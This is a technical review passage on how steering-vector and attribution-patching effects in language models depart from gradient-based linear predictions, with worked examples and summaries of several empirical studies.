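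Adding α times a difference-of-means vector changes every logit in a straight line, so all the bending comes from the output softmax. If token k has probability p_k before steering, its probability at strength α is

p_k(α) = p_k e^(αr_k) / Σ_j p_j e^(αr_j).

Here r_k is the token's average log-probability over the target contexts used to build the vector, minus its average over the other contexts used. It is the rate at which steering raises the token's logit, up to a constant that all tokens share. It is positive for every token in the target concept and zero or negative for every other token.

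The slope of token k's probability at strength α is p_k(α)(r_k − r̄(α)), where r̄(α) is the average rate over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Steering shifts probability towards tokens with high rates, so this average rises as α increases. A token gains probability while its rate is above the average and loses it once the average is higher. Nearly every token's probability therefore has exactly one peak. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest rate, which gain probability at every strength, and those with the lowest rate, which lose it at every strength.

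To illustrate the formula above with invented numbers, suppose a user steers towards joy. The token "happy" starts at a probability of 0.10 with a rate of 1, "ecstatic" starts at 0.01 with a rate of 2, and all other tokens together start at 0.89 with a rate of 0.

| Strength | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Both together | Ratio for "happy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | – |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 1.36 |
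| 2 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.996 | −0.08 |

The probability of "happy" at first rises more than the gradient predicts, peaks at a strength of about 2.2, and by strength 5 is lower than it was without steering, so the predicted change has the wrong sign. The gradient also wrongly predicts which token will gain more. The slope for "happy" at zero strength is nearly five times the slope for "ecstatic", but "ecstatic" is more probable beyond strength 2.3. A user who measured only the probability of "happy" at strength 5 would conclude that steering had backfired, even though the model is almost certain to produce a joyful word.

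The theorem on token probabilities also shows that every token outside the target concept peaks at a lower strength than any token inside it. Each peak's position depends on the prompt, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues argue for choosing the strength separately for each input. For one version of the training data, they prove that target tokens peak at positive strengths when the prompt comes from outside the target concept and the data rarely mix concepts.

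A second theorem covers the average probability of all the tokens in a concept. For the target concept, this average rises at every strength and eventually levels off, and the curve is S-shaped if the strength axis is suitably stretched. If a concept's tokens all have rates no higher than those of the remaining tokens, its average probability falls at every strength. If another concept contains none of the tokens with the highest or lowest rates, its average probability goes to zero as steering becomes very strong in either direction. The discussion after the theorem describes this case as a return to the unsteered value, but the formula and the proof both give zero.

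The third theorem concerns cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, which serves as a measure of general performance. On the training data, small edits increase it by

½ × (average variance of the rates) × α².

The increase in cross-entropy has no linear term, because a perfectly trained model's cross-entropy has zero slope in every direction. A gradient therefore predicts no increase, however large the edit. For the joy example, the formula gives an increase of 0.063 at strength 1, while the exact increase is 0.092. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. That conclusion assumes perfect training, and a real model's cross-entropy may have a nonzero slope on a given collection of text.

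All three theorems apply only to this simplified model.

### Extreme strengths in real transformers

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a result for transformers with attention, MLP layers and normalisation. If h is the residual stream at the steered layer, the final logits are

LN(h + αv + R(α)) Wᵀ,

where LN is the final normalisation, W is the matrix that produces the logits, and R(α) is the sum of everything the later layers add. Each of those layers normalises its input first, so R(α) stays within fixed limits however large α becomes. Eventually αv outweighs both h and R(α), and the final normalisation removes its length. The logits approach LN(v)Wᵀ as α goes to infinity and LN(−v)Wᵀ as it goes to minus infinity. Neither limit depends on the prompt.

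The result requires the edit to act at every position of the prompt. It describes only the limit, not the strength at which the prompt stops mattering or the shape of the curve before the limit. It implies that every logit difference eventually flattens at both large positive and large negative strengths. The linear prediction keeps growing, so the ratio of actual to predicted change must go to zero unless the local slope is zero.

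With RMSNorm and no logit cap, the result can also guarantee a peak, without any knowledge of the layers between the edit and the output. The two limits of a logit difference are then equal and opposite, because LN(−v) = −LN(v). Suppose the limits are 2 and −2, and the logit difference is 3 in the unedited model. The curve ends below its starting point in both directions. If its slope at zero strength is nonzero, the curve must rise at first in one direction and fall later.

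Real transformers also differ from the simplified model in that their cross-entropy levels off as α grows, because the output distribution converges. In the simplified model, cross-entropy keeps growing because nothing limits the logits.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these shapes on eleven models with 9 million to 8 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. They steered towards twelve concepts, such as joy, evil, lying and mathematics. Each steering vector came from 500 generated texts that expressed the concept and 500 that did not, and the shapes were similar with only ten of each.

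They tracked the probabilities of the eight tokens that were most likely at strength 200. As strength increased, most of these probabilities peaked and then declined while a few rose throughout, as in the simplified model. The agreement was weaker when they steered early layers, where the most likely tokens at high strength often had little to do with the concept. These tokens had the most extreme rates at the final layer, but generally not at intermediate layers. Because they chose tokens that end up likely, the plots show little about the rest of the vocabulary.

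Concept probability was measured by sampling 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and asking Gemma 3 12B whether the concept was present. Most curves were roughly S-shaped, but the appendix describes the prediction as only partially verified. In some cases punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated. The judge counted any related word as a success, even in a meaningless sentence, so a rising curve does not show that the steered text was usable.

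One of the irregular curves was partly a measurement error. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the judged concept probability rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise came from the judge misclassifying texts with words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and a stricter judge prompt removed most of it. Peaks in judged behaviour, including those observed in other studies, may therefore come from the judge instead of the steered model.

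Cross-entropy matched the theory more closely. On a million tokens of web text, it rose as the steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at large strengths. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell as steering towards evil got stronger.

These experiments compared the shapes of curves and did not compute gradient forecasts, so they provide no actual-to-linear ratios. The strengths also depend on the length of the vectors, and the researchers raised the maximum strength from 200 to 2,000 after rescaling the vectors to length 1. To choose a strength, they suggest first finding where the output collapses onto a few tokens or stops depending on the prompt, then searching below that point for the strength that most strongly expresses the concept while keeping the rise in cross-entropy within a chosen limit.

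## Gradient scores compared with exact replacement of activations

Comparing attribution patching with activation patching shows how large a gradient estimate's error is in a real model. Including curvature in the estimate, or using gradients from more than one point, removes some of that error.

### Taking gradients along the path

Researchers met this problem in image recognition before they used gradients to study language models. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) studied GoogleNet, a 22-layer network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. For one photograph, the network gave "reflex camera" a score of 0.994. The pixels with the largest gradients lay mostly to the left of the camera and above it. But blacking out those areas raised the score slightly, to 0.997, so they were not needed for the high score.

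They then dimmed 30 random images by multiplying every pixel by a number between 0 and 1, which is a scaling edit applied to the input. As the brightness rose from zero, the score for the top category climbed quickly and then flattened. For most images, it had flattened by a brightness of about 0.2. The scores before the softmax and the activations of intermediate layers flattened too, so the output softmax was not the only cause. Blacking out the whole image reduces the score to about zero, but the slope at full brightness is almost zero, so the gradient predicts almost no change.

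Sundararajan and colleagues proposed averaging the gradient over the whole path from the black image to the full one, a method known as integrated gradients. If F(t) is the output along a path from no edit (t = 0) to the full edit (t = 1), then

F(1) − F(0) = ∫₀¹ F′(t) dt.

The exact effect equals the average slope along the path, whatever the shape of the curve. In practice, the user averages the gradient over a finite number of points, and using more points reduces the error. On 150 images, blacking out the 5,000 top-ranked pixels lowered the score more when the researchers ranked them by averaged gradients than by plain gradients. They caution that images with missing pixels look unnatural, which may by itself lower the score.

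Even a single gradient can be much more accurate if it is taken at the middle of the path. The example edit with a starting slope of 0.4 and a curvature of −0.056 gained 1.3 at strength 5, not the 2.0 predicted from its starting slope. Its slope at strength 2.5 is 0.26, which gives the correct prediction of 0.26 × 5 = 1.3. On a quadratic curve the midpoint slope equals the average slope, so only third-order and higher terms cause an error. Averaging the slopes at the two ends also removes the quadratic error, but it leaves a third-order error twice as large as the midpoint's and opposite in sign.

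Tanyel and Ayvaz checked this relationship by swapping the last residual stream between pairs of prompts. They included every pair in both directions, so averaging the ordinary gradient estimates over a pair amounts to averaging the slopes at both ends. The error of this average and the error of the midpoint estimate had opposite signs in 880 of 882 cases, and the midpoint error was typically 0.52 times as large, close to the predicted half. The midpoint estimate's median distance from the exact effect was between 0.05 and 3.8 percent in each of 13 models. They left out Gemma-2-9B, which caps its logits, after seeing that its results were worse.

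The effect of an edit is easiest to predict at this point in the model, because only the final normalisation and the output matrix come after the edit. At most locations inside the network, the midpoint estimate was still the closer of the two. But the gradient has to be taken at the midpoint of the specific edit being tested. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that when a patch changes the activation along only one direction, the gradient halfway between the two full activations still leaves a second-order error. Using the midpoint estimate for steering would therefore take a separate forward and backward pass for each candidate vector, whereas a single forward pass with the full edit gives the exact effect.

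### Early comparisons in language models

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares gradient estimates with the exact effects of swapping activations on the connections between components, using a four-layer model that completes Python documentation. The correlation was weak, and a straight line fitted to the exact effects as a function of the estimates explained only 27 percent of their variation (R² = 0.27). The line had a slope of 0.531, and the researchers concluded that the gradient overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

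The slope alone is poor evidence that the gradient consistently overestimates the effects. A line fitted in the other direction, to predict the gradient estimate from the exact effect, would have a slope of about 0.51, because the two slopes multiply to R². By the same reasoning, that slope would suggest that the gradient estimates are about half the size of the exact effects. When the points scatter this widely, both slopes can be well below 1 without any consistent overestimate.

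The connections with the most exaggerated estimates provide better evidence. The researchers moved the activation on one of them gradually from its original value to its replacement. The logit difference followed a concave curve, so the slope at the start overstated the final increase. The other outliers they examined behaved the same way. The researchers picked these connections because the estimates were far too high, so the curves explain the largest overestimates but do not show what is typical.

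Despite these errors, the gradient scores were good at identifying important connections. On two of three tasks, they were better than a much slower method based on exact patching at recovering circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. On the third, a version of the slower method did better.

Kramár and colleagues searched Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters for components that the gradient ranks far too low. In one test, the model had to name the country Barcelona is in, and the replacement activations came from a prompt about Beijing. Many of the underrated components were attention queries and keys, and patching them often changed an attention weight substantially. Recomputing the exact attention weights corrected many of these rankings.

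Kramár and colleagues also found errors that arise when large effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a net effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 percent, the estimate is −9.9 for that part and 0.1 overall, a tenth of the true effect. To prevent this, they calculate the gradient repeatedly, each time blocking the paths through a different layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. This adds a backward pass for every layer.

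The method greatly improved the rankings of three badly underrated neurons. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which fits the explanation. The third had no direct effect, so its error must have a different cause.

These components were a small minority. The gradient ranking was only somewhat less useful on a pair of unrelated passages than on carefully matched prompts. Kramár and colleagues did not measure how close the estimated sizes were to the exact ones.

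### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang did compare sizes, and they used the curvature to correct the gradient. If a patch changes an activation a by δ, the exact effect is

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½δᵀHδ + Φ.

The first two terms are the second-order forecast described earlier, and Φ is the remainder. Its size is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L limits how fast the Hessian H changes along the path. Zhang and Wang estimated L from the Hessian at three points, and the resulting limit held in 82 percent of cases on GPT-2 and 95 percent on Gemma-2-2B. A true bound would always hold, but this estimate of L can be too low because three points can miss where the Hessian changes fastest.

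Calculating the quadratic term requires only the product Hδ, which takes three steps:

1. Run the model forward and then backward to get the gradient g, keeping a record of the operations so that another backward pass can differentiate g.
2. Multiply g by δ entry by entry and add up the results, which gives a single number.
3. Run a backward pass from that number while holding δ fixed. The result is Hδ.

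The correction is half the dot product of δ and Hδ. For example, suppose the activation has two entries, x and y, and the output is M = x + xy. At (1, 1) the gradient is (1 + y, x) = (2, 1), so for a patch δ = (1, −0.5) the gradient estimate is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The dot product of the gradient and δ, as a function of x and y, is (1 + y) − 0.5x. Its gradient is Hδ = (−0.5, 1), whose dot product with δ is −1. The correction is therefore −0.5, and the new estimate is 1.0, which exactly matches the output's rise from 2 to 3.

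On Pythia-410M, computing the gradient estimates for all components took 0.8 seconds per prompt, and computing the corrected estimates took 2.2 seconds. According to the appendix, the corrected method is this fast because it computes one product for all components together and reads each component's correction from its own part of the result. But that part also includes interactions with the changes in all the other components, which do not occur when a researcher patches one component alone. Excluding these interactions requires at least one extra backward pass per component, which takes about twice as much compute as measuring that component's effect exactly.

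A second-order correction can make the estimate worse when the curve bends too sharply. On the saturating curve 1 − e^(−α), the actual increase at α = 5 is 0.99, and the linear prediction is 5. The correction subtracts 12.5 and gives −7.5, which is further from the actual value and has the wrong sign.

Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the path into K equal steps, recalculate the gradient and curvature at the start of each, and add up the estimated changes. On the saturating curve, the estimate is 0.79 with five steps and 0.95 with ten. Doubling the number of steps cuts the error to about a quarter, consistent with their error bound, which shrinks as 1/K².

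Extra steps are useful for studying why an estimate failed, but they don't save compute. By the paper's count, five steps take ten backward passes per head, while an exact patch takes one forward pass. Averaging gradients along the path also takes more compute than exact patching. Zhang and Wang estimate that ten gradients per head would take about 25 GPU-days per task for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Each gradient takes about as much compute as three forward passes, so patching each head exactly would take roughly a thirtieth as many GPU-days.

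### How large the errors were

Zhang and Wang tested these methods on GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, in sizes from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They measured the log-probability of the correct next token. In the name-identification task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and they patched in activations from a version with the names swapped. In the greater-than task, the model completes a date range with a later year. For that task and for factual recall, they patched in activations from a copy of the prompt with one token replaced by a random one.

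The table gives the average error on the five attention heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the full range of exact effects. The last column gives Kendall's τ for the uncorrected gradient ranking of all heads.

| Model and task | Gradient alone | Curvature, one step | Curvature, five steps | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 0.35 |
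| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.53 | 9.07 | 6.58 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | 0.41 |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 0.69 |
| Pythia-410M, greater-than | 35.68 | 25.55 | 21.47 | 0.58 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 0.72 |

On GPT-2's name task, five steps removed more than four fifths of the error, so local slope and curvature can account for most of the bending in the response curves of its main heads. On Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches that are too large for a second-order approximation, as in the saturating example. They applied the one-step correction to 13 model and task combinations with valid patches, and this was the only one where it increased the error.

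Some of the remaining errors are hard to explain by curvature. On factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, the error was 40.66 percent with five curvature steps and 40.57 percent with the average of ten gradients. Both methods should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, but here they agree closely with each other while remaining far from the exact measurement. On Pythia-410M's name task, averaging 35 gradients gave an error of 18.47 percent, slightly more than the 17.26 percent with ten. Finer steps therefore seem unlikely to help. The estimates and the exact measurements may differ for a reason unrelated to curvature, such as numerical precision or a detail of how the patch works. If so, curvature accounts for only about 11 of the 51.7 percentage points of error on Gemma's factual recall.

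The gradient was much more accurate for typical heads than for the most important ones. Across all heads and prompts, the median relative error was between 4 and 7 percent in Pythia-410M, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, and the one-step correction reduced it to about 1 percent or less. A user who wants an edit with a large effect will tend to choose from the heads where the gradient is least accurate.

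The error also depends on the type of component. For a patch to the whole residual stream after a layer, the median error was 45 percent in Pythia-410M and 42 percent in GPT-2, about ten times the error for individual heads. This fits the advice of Kramár and colleagues, who expect gradients to work better on small components and recommend exact patching for whole layers. Most steering vectors act on the residual stream, so these errors are more relevant to steering. The one-step correction reduced both to about 14 percent.

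Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the layers after the edit, not from the edited component. This must be true for attention heads, because they edited the head's output after its softmax. Their results for MLP neurons suggest the opposite. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35 percent when they patched a neuron's input and 4 percent when they patched its output, and only the neuron's activation function lies between the two.

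A further test used neurons in layer 23, the last layer counting from zero. Almost no computation follows these neurons, yet the error was still 33 percent when measured in the correct token's logit. The paper's failed local correction is also inconclusive because, as written, it multiplies the activation function's curvature by δ²/2 but leaves out how strongly the neuron's output affects the final measure.

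### Finding the unreliable estimates

Dividing the size of the curvature correction by the size of the gradient estimate gives what Zhang and Wang call the reliability score:

|δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M · δ|).

Despite its name, a higher score means a less reliable estimate. The two-entry example has a score of 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33. A score near 1 means the curvature could cancel or reverse the predicted effect. To second order, the score is how far the ratio of the actual effect to the linear estimate is from 1 when the full patch is applied.

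Zhang and Wang used the score to detect relative errors above 50 percent in 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. The AUC was 0.70, meaning that a component with a large error scored higher than one without in 70 percent of random pairings, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40 percent of the components, including 89 percent of those with large errors. Only 36 percent of the flagged components had a large error, though the rate among all components was about 16 percent.

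Excluding the quarter of components with the smallest changes in activation, or the quarter with the smallest exact effects, substantially raised the score's AUC, to above 0.97 in every model checked. Most of the improvement is probably because relative errors are unstable when the effect is close to zero. The choice of threshold is less settled. In another experiment on Pythia-410M, the same threshold of 0.3 flagged only 7 percent of components.

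Zhang and Wang suggest using the score to decide which estimates to correct. On GPT-2's name task, they report that correcting only the components with scores above 0.1 gave 97 percent of the full improvement with 28 percent of the computation. However, calculating the score already requires the curvature term, and adding that term to every estimate takes almost no further computation. A high score is more useful as a sign that a component needs an exact test.

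### Order

The size of the error is a poor guide to how well the gradient ranks the heads. In the table, Gemma-2-2B's factual recall has both the largest error and the highest τ, while Pythia-410M's name task has the lowest τ with less than half the error. Even small errors can substantially change a ranking if many heads have nearly equal effects.

The one-step correction to the sizes also did little for the overall order, changing τ by at most 0.015. On Pythia-410M's name task, the ranking scores before and after the correction imply that it pushed two of the five most important heads out of the top five.

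The curvature correction did help at the top of the ranking in GPT-2's name task. The gradient had ranked L4H11, a head that detects repeated words, 27th instead of 7th. The correction moved it up to 12th and raised its estimated effect from 0.174 to 0.404, closer to the exact value of 0.765. Its reliability score was 1.32, so a user who tested every flagged head exactly would have found it. With the correction, the estimated top ten included nine of the ten most important heads, up from eight.

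These rankings average the absolute effects over many prompts, and the gradient is less dependable on a single prompt. On Gemma's factual recall, the averaged gradient scores identified the correct five heads, but on individual prompts the gradient's top five included only 47 percent of the five most important heads. This figure ranges from 31 percent for factual recall in Pythia-410M to 88 percent for names in GPT-2. The ranking is therefore more reliable for choosing one edit for a whole set of prompts than for choosing a different edit for each prompt.

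None of these studies reports how often the gradient predicted the wrong sign.

### From swapped activations to chosen directions

In a patching experiment, the two prompts determine the change to the activation, whereas in steering, the user chooses a direction and applies it to prompts that weren't used to create it. A gradient that accurately estimates the effect of swapping two natural activations may therefore still be inaccurate for a steering vector applied at the same location in the model.

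Some of Zhang and Wang's additional experiments are closer to steering. One used what they call zero corruption, which presumably sets a head's output to zero and so would be a scaling edit with α = −1. The gradient's median error was 9 percent for Pythia-410M on the name task, 13 percent for GPT-2 on the same task, and 19 percent for Gemma-2-2B on factual recall. The one-step correction reduced all three errors to 5 percent or less.

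Another experiment used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of learned directions called features. About 2,500 features were patched one at a time at each of two layers of GPT-2. The gradient estimates had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the exact effects. However, a few features with large effects could dominate that figure, and a correlation is unaffected by any error shared by all the estimates. When the whole residual stream was swapped in the same model, the gradient estimates had a median error of 42 percent. The gradient may be accurate for a small move along a single direction even where it fails for a large change at the same place. Most of the features had tiny effects, so a user who pushes hard along one of them may still leave the range where the gradient is accurate.

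The test of output measures was also limited to small effects. For 128 neurons in Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found that the gradient's relative error was 40.9 percent for both probability and log-probability. The two errors could match this closely only if the patches barely changed the probability. Larger edits can give very different ratios for the two measures, as in the two-token example.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that learned directions can depart from the linear prediction in a way that natural swaps do not. At each location, they used gradients to calculate the largest average effect that any one direction could have if the model responded linearly. At least one of three learned directions exceeded that maximum at 4,894 locations. Holding the attention weights fixed removed 85 percent of the effect at those locations, but swaps of the whole activation kept 90 percent of their total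 effect under the same condition. Patches along the learned directions were never longer than the natural difference between the two activations, so their length cannot explain the excess.

Training had selected these directions for their large effects, and the gradient may predict the effect of a difference-of-means vector more accurately. Tanyel and Ayvaz did not test steering and warn that their numbers do not apply to it.

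## The measured linear range of steering directions and scaled activations

Several studies have tested linear predictions on directions and scaling factors chosen by the researcher. In one, the response at strength 1 was usually far from linear. In another, predictions and measurements agreed almost perfectly at strength 0.1. These results are compatible because the studies measured different things at different edit sizes.

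### Tests at strength 1

The least favourable results come from *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, the single-author forum post that derives a radius from three derivatives. It tested eight models with 130 million to 3 billion parameters: three versions of Qwen 2.5, two of Pythia, Gemma 2 2B and two Mamba models, which are not transformers. It used steering directions from seven methods, with random directions as a control, and ran each model on 120 inputs. The post describes the slope and curvature in terms of the model's next-token cross-entropy loss.

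For each direction and input, the author measured the largest strength at which the response was still close to linear. In 43 combinations of model, layer and method, the share of inputs whose response was no longer close to linear at strength 1 ranged from 52 to 100 percent, with a median of 92 percent. In a wider count covering all eight models, the share ranged from 39 to 100 percent, with a median of 89 percent.

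An input that fails the test may still respond strongly in the intended direction, because an effect twice as large as predicted also fails. The post does not report the directions' lengths relative to the activations. If the directions had been half as long, more inputs would probably have passed at strength 1.

The output measure may also have made the test harder. The slope of the next-token loss can be small compared with its curvature, and in the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues the average slope is zero. When the slope is small relative to the curvature, the linear range is short, even for an edit that changes the model's behaviour steadily.

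The author also ran attribution patching on three model families. Wherever the signal was clear enough to measure, the gradient estimate was between 23 and 47 percent of the exact effect, so the actual-to-linear ratio was between about 2.1 and 4.3. A response that gets steeper as strength grows could explain these errors, but saturation cannot, because it would give ratios below 1.

The radius formula helped predict where linearity would end. For inputs where both the predicted and measured radius could be determined, the correlation between them was between 0.49 and 0.80 in every model. These correlations do not show that the predicted radii had the right length. On Gemma, a fit that used all three derivatives predicted the linear range better than one that used only the slope. There were too few samples for Pythia and Mamba to tell whether the same holds for them.

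The author left out a ninth model, RWKV-7, because its computed curvature and third derivative were about 1,000 times larger than expected, probably because of how the software implements that architecture. Checking a few second derivatives against small finite edits can catch such errors before anyone relies on them. All these results come from one person's forum post, so they need independent confirmation.

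### Setting the strength by the formula

Using the radius to choose steering strengths failed on the benchmark SAEBench-Unlearning, where an edit has to remove specific dangerous knowledge from a model while keeping its general ability above a required level. The standard method, which pushes along ten directions at one fixed strength, succeeded. Strengths set by the formula removed less of the knowledge and pushed general ability below the required level at every tolerance the author tried.

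The strength that worked was 3.1 times the radius at the loosest tolerance and 53.7 times at the tightest. The next higher strength, 25 to 430 times the radius depending on the tolerance, also damaged general ability too much. A usable strength therefore existed well outside the linear range, but the author could find it only by testing. The post does not explain the odd result that weaker edits did more damage than the standard one. Staying inside the radius does not prevent damage, because general ability can also decline linearly.

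The formula did better at steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with 15 prompts for each trait. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the formula's strength to the strongest fixed strength on 37 of 45 prompts, for both the size of the effect and the coherence of the text. The count was only 21 with Mistral-7B as judge, and 29 when the steered model judged itself. The strongest fixed strength is also an easy baseline to beat, since it may have been too strong. A comparison with a moderate fixed strength, tuned for each trait, would be more informative.

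### Choosing a layer

A forecast that gets the size of an effect wrong may still identify the best layer to steer. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, predicted how strongly GPT-2-large would respond to an edit at each layer. They computed each layer's derivatives with respect to the last token's activation and kept only 32 dimensions. Multiplying these reduced matrices gives a simplified version of the local slope. They measured the response with a concept score, which is how far the final activation points along a difference-of-means direction.

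The experiment covered ten classification tasks, including toxicity, irony and sentiment. It measured the gain at each layer by adding and subtracting 0.1 times a direction of length 1, on prompts not used for the prediction. The predicted and measured gains ranked the layers almost identically, with Spearman rank correlations of 0.99 or 1.00 on the tasks shown.

This is strong evidence that the slope identifies the right layer for very small edits. The paper does not give the length of the activations, but GPT-2-large activations have 1,280 dimensions. If the entries had a typical size of 1, the activation's length would be about 36, and the edit would be 0.3 percent of that.

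The measurement also hides curvature. Nettasinghe and Joseph define the measured gain as

[F(ε) − F(−ε)] / 2ε,

where ε is the strength. Any quadratic term has the same value at ε and −ε, so it cancels. The earlier example edit gains 1.3 at strength 5 and loses 2.7 at strength −5. This formula gives (1.3 + 2.7) / 10 = 0.4, exactly the local slope, although the linear prediction is wrong in both directions. The agreement remained high over a broad range of strengths between 0.01 and 0.5, but that does not show that an edit in one direction has the predicted effect.

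The average rank correlation was 0.995 in GPT-2-large, but only 0.81 in GPT-2-medium and 0.77 in the smallest GPT-2. Nettasinghe and Joseph conclude that larger models are easier to describe with a small linear model. The smaller models may respond just as linearly, but describing their response may take more than 32 dimensions. Comparing the full gradient with the measured gain would show whether this is the case.

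The researchers also used the predictions to divide an edit among the layers. Spreading it equally over all layers instead often took two to five times as much energy (the sum of the squared strengths) to reach the same change in the concept score. The linear model supplied only the proportions, so the researchers found the overall strength by running the edited model repeatedly until it reached the target.

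*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) predicts the best layer to steer without using a gradient. The method uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix directly to an earlier layer's activation, and measures how often the correct answer gets the highest score. Billa compared this accuracy with the change in the target token's probability after adding a full difference-of-means vector.

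Billa tested 24 concepts in five models. In each model, a concept's highest accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect. Part of this correlation comes from concepts with almost no accuracy and almost no effect. Among concepts with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was 0.50 to 0.52 in two models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three.

On Gemma-2-2B, steering at the layer with the highest accuracy gave at least 99.7 percent of the best possible effect for four of five groups of prompts. For the fifth, geography, the ranking of layers was generally good, but its top choice, layer 25, gave only 0.1 percent of the effect of the best layer, 22.

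Billa explains the method's success with a linear approximation in which the logits after steering should roughly equal the original logits plus the steering vector's projection onto the output. This ignores what the layers in between do to the vector. The projection's score for the target token correlated with the change in probability at 0.73 to 0.84, lower than the correlation for logit-lens accuracy.

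In Gemma-2-2B, steering tended to be less effective at layers where the logits were more sensitive to random edits. Billa measured this sensitivity by nudging the activation in random directions by 1 percent of its length and recording how far the logits moved per unit of nudge. Across layers, sensitivity had a rank correlation of −0.73 to −0.99 with the steering effect. Depth may explain much of this correlation, because sensitivity mostly fell over the later layers while steering became more effective. The finding is not evidence against the local slope, which measures the response along the steering vector rather than in random directions.

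One concept, gender, had a high accuracy of 0.50 but gained only 0.012 in probability. Billa attributes the small gain to the target token already having a probability of about 0.4, which left little room to improve. But a probability of 0.4 can still rise by 0.6, and it is near the steepest part of the two-token curve, where a logit change of only 0.05 produces a gain of 0.012. Saturation could explain the result if the average of 0.4 combines prompts near 0 with prompts near 1, but if it doesn't, the edit hardly moved the logit.

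### Using one linear model for every prompt

The method in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) relies on gradients applying across prompts. It computes each layer's Jacobian once, at the average activation over a set of example prompts. It then uses these Jacobians to calculate how strongly to correct the activation at each layer, and applies the same correction rule to every prompt.

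The paper justifies this by comparing 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B. A similarity score of 1 means that two Jacobians produce their largest outputs in the same few directions and amplify those directions in the same proportions. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in between. For prompts about the same concept, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers.

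The score compares only the directions of the outputs, so it can be high for two Jacobians that respond to different edits. Suppose one Jacobian maps an edit along v to a change along w and maps edits along u to zero, while another maps u to w and v to zero. Both produce changes only along w, so with equal amplification the score is 1, even though steering along v changes the output in the first case and has no effect in the second.

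In a second test, the researchers estimated how fast the error left over by the linear approximation grows with the square of the deviation, using the largest value in a sample of runs. From this they calculated a limit on how far the activation could stray from its target path, and all the measured paths stayed within it. However, the test does not show how large the leftover error was compared with the linear effect, which is needed to calculate the actual-to-linear ratio.

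Steering reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.16 to 0.18 percent in Gemma-2-2B and from 5.14 to 0.12 percent in Llama-3-8B. These reductions are weak evidence about the linear model's accuracy, because the method measures the concept's actual strength at every layer and corrects for any error. Skifstad and colleagues also tested a controller with the same targets and feedback but no Jacobians, which reduced the share to 0.80 percent in Gemma and 0.66 percent in Llama. The Jacobians therefore seem to help, but much of the improvement is possible without them.

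### Curvature around the steered activation

The studies of layer choice and of Jacobians across prompts do not measure the curvature of the response at the strength a user would choose. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* comes closer by computing curvature after adding a difference-of-means vector v at strength 1. In the earlier notation, vᵀHv at that point is F″(1), but the second-order forecast uses F″(0). The two are equal if the curve is exactly quadratic.

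One study covered Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B at three layers each, on sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal. In each of these 36 combinations, the largest estimated curvature in any direction was 50 to 3,727 times the smallest. Two steering vectors of equal length can therefore have very different linear ranges at the same layer.

Removing the 15 most curved directions from a steering vector took away only about 1 to 5 percent of its squared length. According to the paper, this reduces the vector's curvature by a factor of 1.7 to 12, with a median of 4. But that factor is the largest curvature in any direction divided by the 16th largest, so it measures the drop in the upper limit on the vector's curvature. The curvature along the vector itself may fall by much less. For example, if the 15 directions hold 5 percent of the squared length and the factor is 4, they contribute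 at most 0.2 times the new upper limit, while the rest of the vector can contribute up to the full limit.

The paper also treats the factor as independent of strength, on the grounds that the curvature with respect to the vector is proportional to α². This is true only if the model's derivatives stay the same as the activation moves. A larger α moves the activation further, so the derivatives at strength 5 may differ from those at strength 1.

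Steering along only the most curved part of the vector made the unwanted token more likely than the wanted one on 53 to 100 percent of inputs, averaged over ten strengths from 0.25 to 5. Random directions did so on 60 to 86 percent of inputs in most combinations, so the most curved part is clearly worse than a random direction only where its rate is near 100 percent.

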